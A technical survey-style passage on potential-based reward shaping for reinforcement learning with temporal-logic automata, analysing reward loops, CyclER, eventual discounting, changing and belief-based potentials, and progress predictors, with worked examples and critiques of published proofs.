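
Neural networks usually start with estimates near 0. With the published sign, shaping is roughly equivalent to starting with estimates of −0.9 and −1.0, which are lower than anything the agent can earn. The first action the agent tries therefore looks better than those it has not tried, so it has less reason to explore. This would fit the poor results with moving balls, but the equivalence is only approximate for networks, and the explanation was not tested in either paper. Comparing both signs with several initial estimates would test it.

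### Potentials that use more than the automaton

A potential that depends only on the automaton state stays constant between sub-goals, so a robot 20 squares from the coffee machine gets the same shaping reward for a step towards it as for a step away. The theorem also allows potentials Φ(s, q) that depend on both the environment state s and the automaton state q, and Camacho's earlier work on planning defined them in this general form.

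Balakrishnan and colleagues built potentials of this kind in 2022 from symbolic automata, whose transitions carry conditions on measured quantities such as the robot's position. The potential can then rise as the robot comes closer to satisfying the next condition. In the running example, a designer could subtract from Φ(q0) a small amount for every square between the robot and a, so that the robot gains a little with each step towards a. If it turns back, it loses what it gained, so the finer potential does not bring back the loop. The measure of closeness still has to suit the environment, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid with lava showed.

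Bagatella, Krause and Martius (2024), in *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic*, also define the potential on automaton states, but they do not assume that every transition always succeeds. They estimate how likely the automaton is to make each transition and use the values calculated from those estimates as the potential. If a robot on a reaches b only one time in ten, q1 gets a much lower value than it would in the deterministic calculation.

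### Average reward in endless tasks

Discounting suits tasks with an end, but it fits a patrol poorly because it makes the first rounds count for more than later ones. The alternative is to maximise the long-run average reward per step. The clipped progress reward is even more harmful under this measure. A robot that steps on and off *a* forever averages 0.5 per step, while a robot that finishes the task and then rests earns its two rewards once and averages 0. A single completion bonus of any size also averages 0 over an endless run, so it can't make finishing the better choice.

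Potentials work here without the factor γ. Over N steps, the differences Φ(q′) − Φ(q) add up to the last potential minus the first. In the running example this total always lies between −2 and 2, so its average per step tends to 0 as N grows. The extra reward therefore leaves the average reward of every policy unchanged.

Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, developed the theory of reward shaping for average reward, which earlier work had not covered as far as they knew. Their potential depends on the action as well as the state, so shaping lowers the values of different actions by different amounts and can change their order. For example, if two actions have values of 5 and 4 and potentials of 3 and 1, their shaped values are 2 and 3, so the worse action ranks higher. The agent must therefore add the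 potentials back to the learned values before it chooses an action.

Jiang and colleagues derive the potential automatically from a temporal logic formula that expresses advice about safe behaviour rather than the task itself. The agent may learn to ignore this advice if the reward favours something else. Shielding, by contrast, uses a program to block every action that could violate the formula. If the advice is wrong, a shield can permanently exclude the best action, whereas a potential only makes that action less attractive at the start. In their experiments, the same algorithm learned faster with shaping than without it. Shaping also reached the optimal policy with imperfect advice in cases where shielding failed.

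### A comparison of two automaton potentials in 2026

Value iteration and path length can give quite different potentials for the same automaton. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) compared one potential of each kind as part of a method for safe learning. The method trains a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy to minimise the probability of ever breaking a safety rule. When the task policy proposes an action that is too risky, the backup policy acts instead.

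The automaton in this method accepts a run when the run breaks the rule, so the agent should avoid acceptance. The backup policy incurs a cost of 1 for a violation, and shaping adds γv(q′) − v(q) to that cost. One choice of v comes from value iteration, following Toro Icarte and colleagues but with a lower discount factor than the one used for learning, which spreads the values further apart. States close to a violation have high values, so approaching a violation raises the cost. The other choice is the number of transitions in the shortest path back to the automaton's initial state. This choice, inspired by Shah and colleagues' work on cycles in endless tasks, rewards the agent for getting out of danger quickly.

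The test used a 15-by-15 grid where the agent's action fails one time in ten and each coloured goal gives a reward of 1. Learning was slightly unstable and converged to a suboptimal result with the value-iteration potential, but was more stable and converged to the optimum with the shortest-path potential. Goodall and Belardinelli repeated the test with QL-λ, a simpler method that subtracts a fixed multiple of the cost from the task reward. The value-iteration potential made QL-λ collapse to a policy that was as safe as possible but earned no reward, while the shortest-path potential improved both safety and reward. Both methods converged slowly without sharing experience between automaton states.

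The comparison covers one grid, and the two potentials differ in what they measure as well as in how the program calculates them. One reflects how close a violation is, and the other how far the agent is from the safe initial state. The result therefore does not show that path lengths are better than value iteration in general. The comparison also includes no task where the agent is trying to reach acceptance.

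The usual theorem also does not clearly cover the backup policy. Its costs are not discounted until a violation occurs, but the shaping term contains γ. That term equals v(q′) − v(q) minus a remainder of (1 − γ)v(q′). At γ = 0.99, the remainder lowers the agent's cost by 0.01 on every step that ends in a state with value 1. This is the lingering bonus again, now for staying close to a violation. The shortest-path potential has the same defect, and it also assigns an infinite value to violations, which the theorem does not allow. The theorem applies more clearly to QL-λ. If QL-λ discounts penalties and rewards alike, the value-iteration potential leaves its optimal policies unchanged, and the collapse was a failure to learn them.

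The structure of the rule may account for part of the difference. Goodall and Belardinelli give the automaton in this test 22 states, which matches their description of a rule with a deadline. (They label it as a different rule, but elsewhere they give that rule four states.) Under the deadline rule, after touching a square marked B, the agent must reach one marked M and stay there for two steps, all within ten steps. Until the deadline, the automaton moves closer to a violation on every step, so the value-iteration potential penalises the agent whether it walks towards M or away from it. The shortest path back to the initial state leads through M however much time is left, so the other potential changes mainly when the agent reaches M.

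## 2020 to 2025: paying once per transition until the automaton accepts

A robot that patrols between two rooms forever has to repeat a cycle, so it cannot learn to patrol from a reward function that gives nothing on cycles. Rewards for irreversible progress stop once the patrol has begun, and potential-based shaping adds nothing to the long-run average reward of any patrol, good or bad. The designer needs a reward function that keeps rewarding cycles that satisfy the task and stops rewarding all others.

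### Remembering which accepting sets the agent has visited

*Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio, 2020) uses generalised Büchi automata, which have several accepting sets of transitions and accept a run that uses transitions from every set infinitely often. In its example, a robot must keep returning to both room a and room b and never enter certain forbidden rooms. The automaton needs only two states, one for when the robot has avoided the forbidden rooms and a trap state for when it has entered one. Entering a belongs to one accepting set and entering b to the other.

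If every accepting transition earned a reward, the robot could earn as much by walking in and out of room a forever as by alternating between the rooms. Oura and colleagues prevent this with a memory vector that has one bit for each accepting set, all starting at 0. When the robot takes a transition in a set, that set's bit becomes 1, and as soon as all the bits are 1 they return to 0. The robot earns a reward only if the set's bit was 0 before the transition. With a reward of 1, entering the rooms in the order a, a, b, a, b earns 1, 0, 1, 1 and 1.

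Their main lemma is that any group of states a policy settles into contains rewarded transitions either from all the accepting sets or from none. In a finite product MDP, a run under a fixed policy ends up in such a group, never leaves it, and uses every transition available to it there infinitely often. Suppose a robot settled into a group where it was rewarded for entering a but never for entering b. To be rewarded for a repeatedly, it would need the bit for a to keep returning to 0, which happens only if the bit for b keeps changing to 1. But the robot would be rewarded for entering b each time that bit changed, which contradicts the supposition. A policy that fails the specification therefore gets no reward in the states it settles into.

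The robot can still earn reward before it fails, so the accompanying theorem requires a discount factor close to 1. Suppose the robot can enter a on its first step and b on its second, but then falls into a forbidden room. Its return is 1 + γ. A safe patrol elsewhere earns 1 every 20 steps. At γ = 0.9, the safe patrol returns 0.15 and the failing route returns 1.9. At γ = 0.99, the safe patrol returns 4.54 and the failing route 1.99. As γ approaches 1, the return from a lasting patrol grows without limit, while the return from a failing one stays bounded.

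The theorem guarantees only a policy with a nonzero chance of satisfying the specification. Oura and colleagues count any such policy as satisfying it, and they leave maximising that chance to future work.

In Oura and colleagues' experiment, eight rooms open onto one corridor. From the corridor, the robot reaches its chosen room with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays there. They compared their method with a conversion to an ordinary Büchi automaton, which has a single accepting set and fixes the order of the visits. Over 100 training sessions both approaches learned an optimal policy, but the memory-vector method converged faster. It rewards the robot for visiting either room, in either order, whereas the conversion rewards only a full round. However, its automaton is larger by a factor of about (2ⁿ − 1)/n for n accepting sets, which is 1.5 for two sets and about 102 for ten.

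An earlier method, by Hasanbeig and others, shows why the agent has to see the memory. It also tracks the accepting sets not yet visited, but only inside the reward calculation. The robot is therefore in the same corridor and the same automaton state whether it has just left a or b. A policy that always takes the same action in a given state must send it to the same room every time, so the robot never completes a patrol. Adding the memory vector to the state distinguishes the two situations, so the policy can choose a different room in each.

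### Discounting acceptances instead of time

Even a reward that pays only for acceptance can lead the agent to the wrong policy in an endless task, because ordinary discounting favours frequent acceptances over certain ones. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, give an example with two actions. Action A always leads to an accepting state that the agent revisits every two steps. Action B leads with probability α to an accepting state that the agent revisits on every step, and otherwise to a dead end. With a reward of 1 per visit, the returns are

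A: 1/(1 − γ²),

B: α/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.6, A returns 50.25 and B returns 60, so the agent chooses B for its more frequent visits despite a 40% chance of failure. B has the higher return whenever α exceeds 1/(1 + γ). This threshold approaches 1/2 only as γ approaches 1, although Voloshin and colleagues give it as 1/2 for every discount factor.

Their remedy, eventual discounting, multiplies later rewards by γ only when the run visits an accepting state. The first visit is worth 1, the second γ and the third γ², however many steps lie between them. Every run that visits accepting states infinitely often is therefore worth 1/(1 − γ). In the example, A is now worth 100 and B 60.

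A run that accepts k times and then fails has value (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). Multiplying all values by 1 − γ gives a success the value 1 and a failure the value 1 − γᵏ, which is at most k log(1/γ), using the natural logarithm. A policy's scaled value therefore differs from its probability of success by at most log(1/γ) times the average number of acceptances in its failing runs. Voloshin and colleagues conclude that the best policy under eventual discounting falls short of the highest achievable probability of success by at most 2 log(1/γ) times the largest such average over all policies. At γ = 0.99, if no policy's failing runs accept more than five times on average, the shortfall is at most 0.10.

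The bound is useless if failing runs can accept arbitrarily often. At γ = 0.99, a run that completes 100 rounds and then breaks the rule is worth 63% as much as one that never breaks it. Voloshin and colleagues suspect that avoiding this in general requires strong assumptions about the environment, since the two kinds of run are indistinguishable until one fails.

Eventual discounting makes reward loops more dangerous. Under ordinary discounting, stepping on and off *a* forever earned 50.25 in the running example, so a large enough completion bonus could beat it. Eventual discounting does not shrink rewards between acceptances, so the same loop earns 1 on every lap, its total grows without limit, and no finite bonus can beat it. A designer who wants to combine eventual discounting with rewards for intermediate steps must therefore prevent these loops in some other way.

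### The steps of CyclER

Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Policy Optimization with Temporal Logic Constraints*, made this combination in CyclER, short for Cycle Experience Replay. Shah and colleagues published a revised version in 2025 in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The method works as follows:

1. Before training, the program lists the automaton's paths to acceptance and its cycles from acceptance back to acceptance.
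2. During an episode, the program keeps a record with one bit for each transition of the automaton. A bit changes from 0 to 1 when the agent uses its transition.
3. For each listed route c, which has |c| transitions, the program notes a reward of 1/|c| whenever the agent uses a transition of c whose bit is still 0.
4. When the automaton accepts, or the episode ends, the program adds up what each route would have paid since the last acceptance. It gives the agent the rewards of the route with the highest total and ignores the others.
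5. At acceptance, all the bits return to 0. From then on the program uses the list of cycles instead of the list of paths.

In Shah and colleagues' task with red, green and yellow regions, the automaton has three paths to acceptance. The agent can be in all three regions at once, visit red and then yellow and green together, or visit red, green and yellow in turn. If an episode ends after the agent has visited red and then green, the rewards for the three paths are 0, 1/2 and 2/3, so the program uses the last path. Nobody has to tell the program that the other two are impossible, because the agent never gets far enough along either of them to earn the highest reward.

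They justify the record with a small automaton in which state 3 is accepting. The wanted cycle runs from 3 to 1 to 2 and back to 3, and a side loop runs from 1 to 2 to 0 and back to 1. Both include the transition from 1 to 2. Without the record, an agent on the side loop would earn a reward of 1/3 per lap forever and never return to state 3. With it, the transition from 1 to 2 earns a reward once, and again only after the automaton has accepted.

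In the running example, the only path to acceptance has two transitions, so each is worth 1/2. The next table shows a robot that steps onto a, steps off again, and then completes the task.

| Move | Automaton | Transitions already in the record | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onto a | q0 to q1 | none | 1/2 |
| Back off a | q1 to q0 | q0 to q1 | 0 |
| Onto a again | q0 to q1 | q0 to q1, q1 to q0 | 0 |
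| Onto b | q1 to q2 | q0 to q1, q1 to q0 | 1/2, and the record clears |

A robot that steps on and off a forever earns 1/2 once. Finishing earns 1, or about 100 at γ = 0.99 if the run continues, because the automaton stays in q2 and accepts again on every step. This scheme needs no completion bonus, and it restores the reward for reaching a that the no-return condition had removed. However, it gives the robot little reason to finish quickly. Under eventual discounting, a robot that circles a thousand times before finishing earns as much in an endless run as one that finishes at once. Delay reduces the total reward only if the episode has a time limit.

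### Why the policy has to observe the record

A policy trained with CyclER receives the environment state, the automaton state and the record. Without the record, the robot's state would be the same before its first visit to a and its second, although the first earns a reward of 1/2 and the second earns none. The agent could only learn an average of the two. Oura and colleagues' robot in the corridor had the same problem.

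When the robot falls back from q1 to q0, the automaton returns to its starting state, but the record has changed and cannot change back before acceptance. The total reward the program has given since the last acceptance equals the largest share the agent has used of any listed route. Until the next acceptance, this share can rise but not fall, even if the agent loses progress on the task.

The enlarged state can take a very large number of values. Shah and colleagues' automata have between 9 and 35 transitions, and 35 bits, one per transition, have about 34 billion combinations. Most of these never occur, and a neural network can take the bits as inputs without storing a value for each combination, but a method that stores values in tables would struggle. The program also has to track between 4 and 44 cycles in each automaton. Shah and colleagues noticed no significant slowdown but expect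 the extra work could matter for more complex specifications.

CyclER helps less when the automaton has few transitions. For the task "eventually stay in region x forever", there are no intermediate transitions to reward, so the agent receives the same reward as it would without CyclER.

### Results in three environments

Shah and colleagues tested CyclER in three simulated environments:

- **FlatWorld:** a flat plane where the agent must keep visiting red, green and yellow regions and avoid a blue one.
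- **ZonesEnv:** an arena where a robot must keep visiting four coloured zones.
- **ButtonsEnv:** a larger arena where a robot must keep pressing two buttons without touching moving obstacles called gremlins.

Each environment also has its own reward, unrelated to the specification. FlatWorld and ButtonsEnv give small bonuses for entering certain areas, and ZonesEnv gives a small penalty for entering hazard areas. The agent maximises this additional reward plus λ times the reward for the specification, where λ is a weight chosen by the designer. Shah and colleagues prove that a large enough λ makes the specification take priority. The λ they require depends on how far the second-best policies fall behind the best on the specification. Designers seldom know this gap, so Shah and colleagues tried several values of λ.

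The main baseline rewards only acceptance and uses Voloshin and colleagues' counterfactual experience replay, which shares experience between automaton states much as CRM does for reward machines. Two other baselines, TLTL and BHNR, base their reward on the formula's robustness. The next table gives the average number of visits to an accepting state. For each method, Shah and colleagues trained agents with five random seeds and ran the best policies 50 times, using longer episodes than in training to allow time for repeated visits.

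| Reward for the specification | FlatWorld | ZonesEnv | ButtonsEnv |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Acceptance only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Acceptance only, without the additional reward | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| TLTL | not tested | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BHNR | not tested | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The agents in the second row mostly learned to collect the additional reward instead. In FlatWorld they earned an average of 103.4 from it, compared with 45.3 under CyclER, and in ButtonsEnv 118.8 compared with 30.4. Without the additional reward, the same method sometimes completed a round, but less often than CyclER. On an easier FlatWorld task with two regions and no additional reward, both methods learned to patrol, and CyclER learned faster. Rewarding intermediate transitions therefore helps even without a competing reward, though it helps much more with one. CyclER also needs a suitable weight. In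 FlatWorld its agents never reached acceptance with λ = 100, but reached it about twice per run with λ = 300 or 400.

The TLTL and BHNR agents increased their shaped rewards without ever meeting the specification. This resembles the bicycle case, but Shah and colleagues do not show that looping was the cause. TLTL's scoring is a better explanation. TLTL gives one score to a whole episode, so there is no separate reward for an agent to collect twice, but that score is a poor measure of success on endless tasks. By Shah and colleagues' account, a run that safely visits red and green can score lower than one that enters only the forbidden blue region. A run that completes the round three times scores about the same as one that completes it once.

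Shah and colleagues also never trained an agent with CyclER's rewards but without the record, so their experiments don't test the record's effect. Some of their tasks were unlikely to reveal one anyway. In ButtonsEnv, an agent that has pressed one button keeps that progress until it presses the other, and touching a gremlin fails the task permanently. A natural automaton for this task therefore gives the agent no way to undo progress and be rewarded for it again. The claim that the record stops loops rests on the argument about bits, which is sound, while the experiments are evidence that CyclER speeds up learning.

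### Partial credit when there is only one attempt

As with payment for irreversible progress, the most that an agent can earn without finishing may still be enough to mislead it. Suppose the robot in the running example has a single attempt and can choose between two places where a and b are adjacent. At the slippery place it is sure to reach a, but the step to b succeeds with probability 0.2. At the other place a weak bridge leads to a and holds with probability 0.5, after which the step to b is certain. Any fall ends the attempt. CyclER's expected rewards are

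slippery place: 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.6,

weak bridge: 0.5 × (1/2 + 1/2) = 0.5.

The agent maximizes its reward by choosing the slippery place, so it completes the task 20% of the time when it could have done so 50% of the time. This happens without a reward loop. A completion bonus above 1/3 would reverse the choice here, but the bonus needed depends on probabilities that the designer usually doesn't know.

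Shah and colleagues nevertheless prove that the best policy under CyclER satisfies the specification with nearly the highest possible probability. Their Lemma C.3 excludes the example by assuming that runs never end. A successful run then goes on accepting and is worth 1/(1 − γ), while a run that fails before its first acceptance still earns less than 1. In an endless version of the example, where a robot that completes the task stays in q2, the two choices are worth

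slippery place: 0.2/(1 − γ) + 0.8 × 1/2,

weak bridge: 0.5/(1 − γ).

The bridge is now the better choice for any γ above 0.25. At γ = 0.99, it is worth 50, compared with 20.4 for the slippery place.

The lemma makes two further assumptions. There must be a number M that bounds how late a failing run can visit an accepting state, whichever policy the agent follows, and γ must be at least (1 − ε)^(1/(M+1)), where ε is the tolerated loss in probability. With M = 100 and a tolerance of 0.05, γ must be at least 0.9995. At γ = 0.99, which Shah and colleagues used in ZonesEnv and ButtonsEnv, M = 100 allows a loss of up to 0.64. (As printed, the lemma compares the value itself with a probability. It should first multiply the value by 1 − γ, as the preceding lemma does.)

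Training episodes end, so the better choice depends on how many times a successful agent can accept before then. If there is time for two acceptances at γ = 0.99, a success is worth 1.99, and the bridge is better than the slippery place, by 0.995 to 0.798. If there is time for only one, the slippery place is better, by 0.6 to 0.5, as before. Training episodes in the three environments lasted 120, 700 and 750 steps. The trained agents averaged about two acceptances in the longer test episodes, so many training episodes may have had time for at most one. The experiments did not include a choice like the one between the slippery place and the bridge, so they do not show how often partial credit misleads an agent in practice.

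### When getting closer also earns reward

In ZonesEnv and ButtonsEnv, Shah and colleagues used a variant of CyclER that also rewards the agent for getting closer to its next transition. Each fact in the specification has a measure of how nearly true it is, for example minus the distance to the red zone. If ρ is this measure for the next transition on route c, a move from s to s′ earns

(ρ(s′) − ρ(s)) / ((ρmax − ρmin) × |c|).

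The division keeps the total for one direct approach to at most 1/|c|.

The published condition for this reward conflicts with the explanation around it. The formula rewards the agent only on a step that makes an unused transition of the route. But Shah and colleagues write that the variant can give the reward more than once per transition, and in their worked example the agent earns a reward for moving nearer to green before it arrives. If the formula is right, total reward is still limited, but most of the guidance disappears. If the explanation is right, the agent is rewarded for every step towards a transition it has not yet made, and the record of used transitions no longer prevents loops.

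Walking back and forth within one automaton state would still earn nothing, provided that the program subtracts reward when the agent moves away. An appendix mentions only rewards for positive changes, and if the program ignored negative ones, the agent could circle as the bicycle did. Even with the subtraction, the agent can earn the same reward again if the automaton returns to an earlier state. Suppose a robot must visit a and then reach b without touching c, and must start again from a if it touches c. The squares a and b are 10 apart, the greatest distance in the environment, and c lies two squares short of b, where the robot can walk round it. The robot visits a and walks 8 squares towards b, which earns 8/10 × 1/2 = 0.4. It then steps on c, which returns the automaton to its start state. The robot can now walk back to a without a penalty, because the transition it is approaching is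 already in the record. When it reaches a, the automaton moves forward again, and the robot can earn another 0.4 because the transition to acceptance is still unused.

Three laps earn 1.2, more than completing the task once. Since eventual discounting does not reduce rewards between acceptances, an endless run of such laps earns more than any patrol or completed task. The original version of CyclER would have given the robot a reward of 1/2 for its first visit to a and nothing afterwards.

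Shah and colleagues' proof covers only the original version, because it relies on each transition giving a reward of 1/|c| once. The variant used in ZonesEnv and ButtonsEnv therefore has no guarantee, although its agents did complete those tasks. A designer could restore the limit by also recording the closest the agent has come to each transition since the last acceptance, and rewarding it only when it gets closer. The robot's second walk towards b would then bring no reward until it came within two squares, and the policy would need these distances as input as well as the bits.

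## 2012 to 2026: progress signals that change or are estimated during training

In the methods described so far, the designer fixes every potential before training, and the training program always has access to the automaton state. If the program instead revises the potentials during training, the reward loop can return, because the robot may lose less reward on leaving a state than it gained on entering it. Further questions about the total reward arise when the program has to estimate the automaton state or has no automaton.

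### A potential that changes between entering and leaving

In the running example, suppose Φ(q0) is 0 and Φ(q1) is 1 when the robot steps onto a. While the robot stands there, the program changes Φ(q1) to 0. The next table compares two ways of calculating the shaping reward at γ = 0.99.

| Step | Using only the current potentials | Charging the potential held on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Onto a | 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99 | 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99 |
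| Back off a | 0.99 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Discounted total | 0.99 | 0.99 − 0.99 × 1 = 0 |

With only the current potentials, the robot gains 0.99 from the loop. If the revision is permanent, it can collect this gain only once. But if Φ(q1) returns to 1 whenever the robot is away, as it might in a program that gives high potentials to states the agent hasn't visited lately, looping forever earns about 49.7, nearly as much as under the clipped progress reward.

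The second column follows a rule from Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*. They write the potential as Φ(s, t), where t is the time at which the agent arrived in state s, and set the shaping reward to

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t).

The program has to remember one extra number, the potential of the present state at the moment the agent entered it. What the agent receives on entering a state is then exactly what it pays on leaving, one step later and discounted accordingly. The sum telescopes as it does for a fixed potential, and an endless run collects −Φ(s₀, t₀) in shaping reward whatever the agent does. (The potentials must stay bounded, or the last term may not shrink to zero.)

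So the best action in each state remains the best. When several agents learn together, the Nash equilibria (combinations of policies from which no agent gains by changing only its own) also stay the same. The potential never has to converge. Some earlier researchers had thought that an agent could not converge until its potential did, but Devlin and Kudenko used random potentials that never stabilise in their demonstration.

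Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial value estimates fails when the potential changes during training, because the initial estimates don't include later changes. If the potential of the next state has risen by 1 since training began and the learning rate is 0.1, the first update of an agent with shaping differs by 0.099 from that of an agent that starts with the original potential added to its value estimates. For a single agent, Devlin and Kudenko expect such differences to affect only exploration and to disappear by the end of training.

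A changing potential can mislead an agent that doesn't observe what makes it change. Suppose acceptance earns 1, Φ(q2) is 0, and the agent keeps one value for each action in q1. Suppose also that it tried stepping onto b when Φ(q1) was 1, and stepping back when Φ(q1) was 0. The recorded value of stepping onto b is 1 − 1 = 0, while that of stepping back and finishing later is about 0.98, so the agent prefers the worse action. The errors cancel only if the agent tries both actions equally often at each value of the potential.

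According to Bahrpeyma, a potential that depends only on time leaves the optimal policies unchanged in a process whose state includes the time. If the potential depends on the agent's value estimates, stored experience or current policy, the state must include those too, and a guarantee for that larger process does not carry over to the original MDP. The distinction matters for recent work such as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, which relies on the 2012 result to justify improving its potential throughout training.

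Kwon and colleagues' updated distances avoid the problem in the table, since they change only between episodes and no loop can span a change.

In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any extra reward, including a clipped progress reward, into a changing potential that depends on the action as well as the state and time. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that this conversion can alter the optimal policy. Their alternative reduces the extra reward to zero by the end of training. A loop then earns no extra reward in the final stage, but an agent that has already learned to circle still has to unlearn it.

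### Potentials when the automaton state is uncertain

A robot with imperfect sensors can't determine for certain which automaton state it is in. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives the agent a belief, a probability for each automaton state. Its method, Prob-IRM, also learns the reward machine from the agent's noisy experience. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) extends the method from tables to neural networks.

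The belief starts from the sensor readings. In one of their examples, coffee machines stand on 2 of the 108 squares of an office grid, and a coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, both when there is coffee and when there isn't. Most squares have no coffee, so even this sensor gives about one false alarm for every two true ones. By Bayes' rule, when the sensor fires, the probability of coffee is

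0.99 × 2/108 ÷ (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

The program then moves that share of the belief along the automaton's transition for coffee. The potential of a belief is the average potential of the automaton states, weighted by the probability of each state, and the program calculates the shaping reward from the change in this average.

In the running example, q0, q1 and q2 could have potentials of −2, −1 and 0. A robot that is certain it is in q0 steps onto a, and its sensor reading leaves it 65% sure that it is in q1. The average potential is now 0.35 × (−2) + 0.65 × (−1) = −1.35, and at γ = 0.99 the step earns 0.66, compared with 1.01 for a robot with perfect sensors. If the robot then steps off and is certain it is back in q0, it earns −0.63. The discounted total for the lap is 0.0398, the same as with perfect sensors, because the sum telescopes over beliefs as it does over states.

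Noise would make a clipped reward worse. The expected distance to acceptance falls by 0.65 at each false alarm and rises again at the next reading, so a robot could repeatedly collect a reward of 0.65 while standing still on a blank square.

The potential leaves the optimal policies unchanged only if the policy observes the belief and the next belief depends only on the current belief and the latest step. Prob-IRM's rule for updating beliefs satisfies the second condition. The 2024 version rounded beliefs to a fixed number of decimals to fit them into a table, which merged beliefs with slightly different potentials, so the potentials cancel only approximately. The network in the 2026 version takes the unrounded belief as input.

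Neither condition requires the belief to be accurate, but the task reward does, because Parac and colleagues calculate it from the belief too. With a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, the agent receives the increase in its belief that it has succeeded, minus the increase in its belief that it has failed. Shaping preserves the policies that are optimal for this reward, but if the belief is wrong, those policies may not complete the task.

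The belief can drift far from the truth. At every step the program uses the same prior probability, as though the robot might be on any square. When the robot waits on a blank square, each step adds about 0.0067 on average to the estimated probability that it has found coffee, mostly through false alarms. The automaton for the coffee task has no transition back to the state without coffee, so these additions accumulate. After 100 steps the estimate averages 49%, even though the robot never fetched any coffee. The agent is therefore rewarded for noise, but the loop is limited because waiting can't yield more than the full reward for success.

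Parac and colleagues observed the effect of this accumulation when they made all three relevant sensors noisy. Their program ends an episode once the belief in success or failure reaches 0.5, and false detections could shift belief to the accepting state too early. Agents with a correct handwritten machine did worse than agents with a learned one, in which less probability shifted towards acceptance.

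The published potential equals the number of machine states minus the distance to acceptance. It is therefore highest at acceptance, and the program must reset it to 0 when an episode ends for the usual guarantee to hold. A failed state is infinitely far from acceptance, so the program uses a large number for that distance. With perfect sensors, this number matters only when the robot fails. But if the number is 1,000 and the robot estimates a 1% chance that it has broken a decoration, the average potential drops by about 10, which is ten times the reward for finishing.

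In the 2024 experiments, shaping made agents reach high performance in far fewer episodes, and the benefit grew as noise increased. The larger 2026 study found a smaller effect on the same coffee task, with faster learning, slightly higher returns, and little difference between noise levels. Parac and colleagues suggest the effect is smaller because their agents now gather more experience before learning the first machine, and so depend less on shaping to expose that machine's mistakes. They attribute the faster learning to signals for partial completion. In their worked example, however, the states with and without coffee have the same potential, because the machine has a direct transition to acceptance for a square with both coffee and office. Fetching coffee therefore earns nothing extra. A learned machine may lack that transition, in which case fetching coffee would be rewarded.

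None of their tasks lets the automaton undo progress. Agents fetch coffee and mail, visit four places in order, or touch coloured balls in sequence. The results therefore show how belief-based potentials affect learning speed, while the argument that they prevent loops relies on the telescoping sum. Learning the machine during training doesn't bring back the changing-potential loop either, because the program discards the old policy whenever it adopts a new machine.

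### Predicting success without an automaton

Sometimes there is no usable automaton. A translation from temporal logic can be too large to build, and some tasks require counting without a limit, which no finite automaton can do. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) replaces the automaton with a second neural network. This predictor takes as input everything the agent has seen and done in the current attempt and estimates the probability that the agent will satisfy the specification under its present policy. After each batch of attempts, the program compares the estimates with what happened and corrects the network.

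The agent earns reward only for satisfying the specification, not for raising the prediction. The predictor passes its internal features, the numbers from which it makes its estimate, to the agent's policy as an additional input. Because there are no shaping rewards, nothing has to telescope. A robot that steps on and off a forever may move the prediction up and down, but it earns nothing for doing so. The drawback is that reward is sparse, and the method converged more slowly than the methods it was compared with.

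Brozovich and colleagues prove that the features can replace the automaton state. They assume that the estimates are within ε of the true probabilities and that, in any given environment state, two different automaton states have success probabilities more than 4ε apart. Then two histories that end in the same environment state have estimates within 2ε of each other exactly when their automaton states are the same. So some policy based on the environment state and the features does as well as the best policy that uses the whole history. They don't prove that training finds such a policy.

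The second assumption is hard to meet. Success probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so an automaton with 137 states needs estimates accurate to within 0.002. Whether the assumption holds also depends on the agent's behaviour. If a robot circles between q0 and q1 forever, its probability of success is 0 in both states, so accurate estimates cannot distinguish them. The same problem arises for an agent that has never succeeded, so the guarantee is missing early in training, when it would be most useful.

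The experiments used a simulated four-legged robot and a ten-by-ten grid. The robot had to keep visiting two landmarks, go to a third whenever it touched a fourth, and avoid a fifth and another moving robot. Over five runs, Actor-Predictor averaged a reward of 0.0905, compared with 0.0724 for Shah and colleagues' CyclER and 0.0566 for acceptance-only reward with shared experience. Actor-Predictor's lead over CyclER is uncertain because the standard deviation of CyclER's results, 0.0216, was larger than the 0.0181 gap between the two averages.

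On the grid, the agent had to complete one errand n times and then a second errand n times, with n as large as possible. Four of five Actor-Predictor runs reached n = 9 and the other stopped at 1. CyclER reached 2, although its automaton could count to 15, and ordinary methods without a predictor stayed at 1. Brozovich and colleagues also weighted attempts exponentially by their reward, and when they reduced this weighting, their method stayed at 1 too. They didn't use the weighting with the ordinary methods, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the weighting from that of the predictor.

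A direct test of the features is more convincing. A linear classifier given the trained predictor's internal state identified the correct automaton state more than 99% of the time in two tasks for the four-legged robot. On the grid it was correct 94% of the time, though results varied widely between runs.

### Distances from a graph of past attempts

Language-model agents that shop online or do household chores in text-based simulations seldom have a formal specification. They usually learn only at the end whether an attempt succeeded. Feng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RewardFlow*, estimate progress from the attempts themselves:

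1. The agent makes several attempts at the same task.
2. The program merges equivalent situations from different attempts, such as the same product page with the same options selected, into the nodes of a graph. Each valid action that the agent took becomes an arrow from one node to the next.
3. It counts the fewest arrows from each node to an observed success. The potential is 1 at success and shrinks by a constant factor per arrow, for instance to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. Nodes with no path to success have potential 0.
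4. Each action earns the potential of the next node minus that of the present one.

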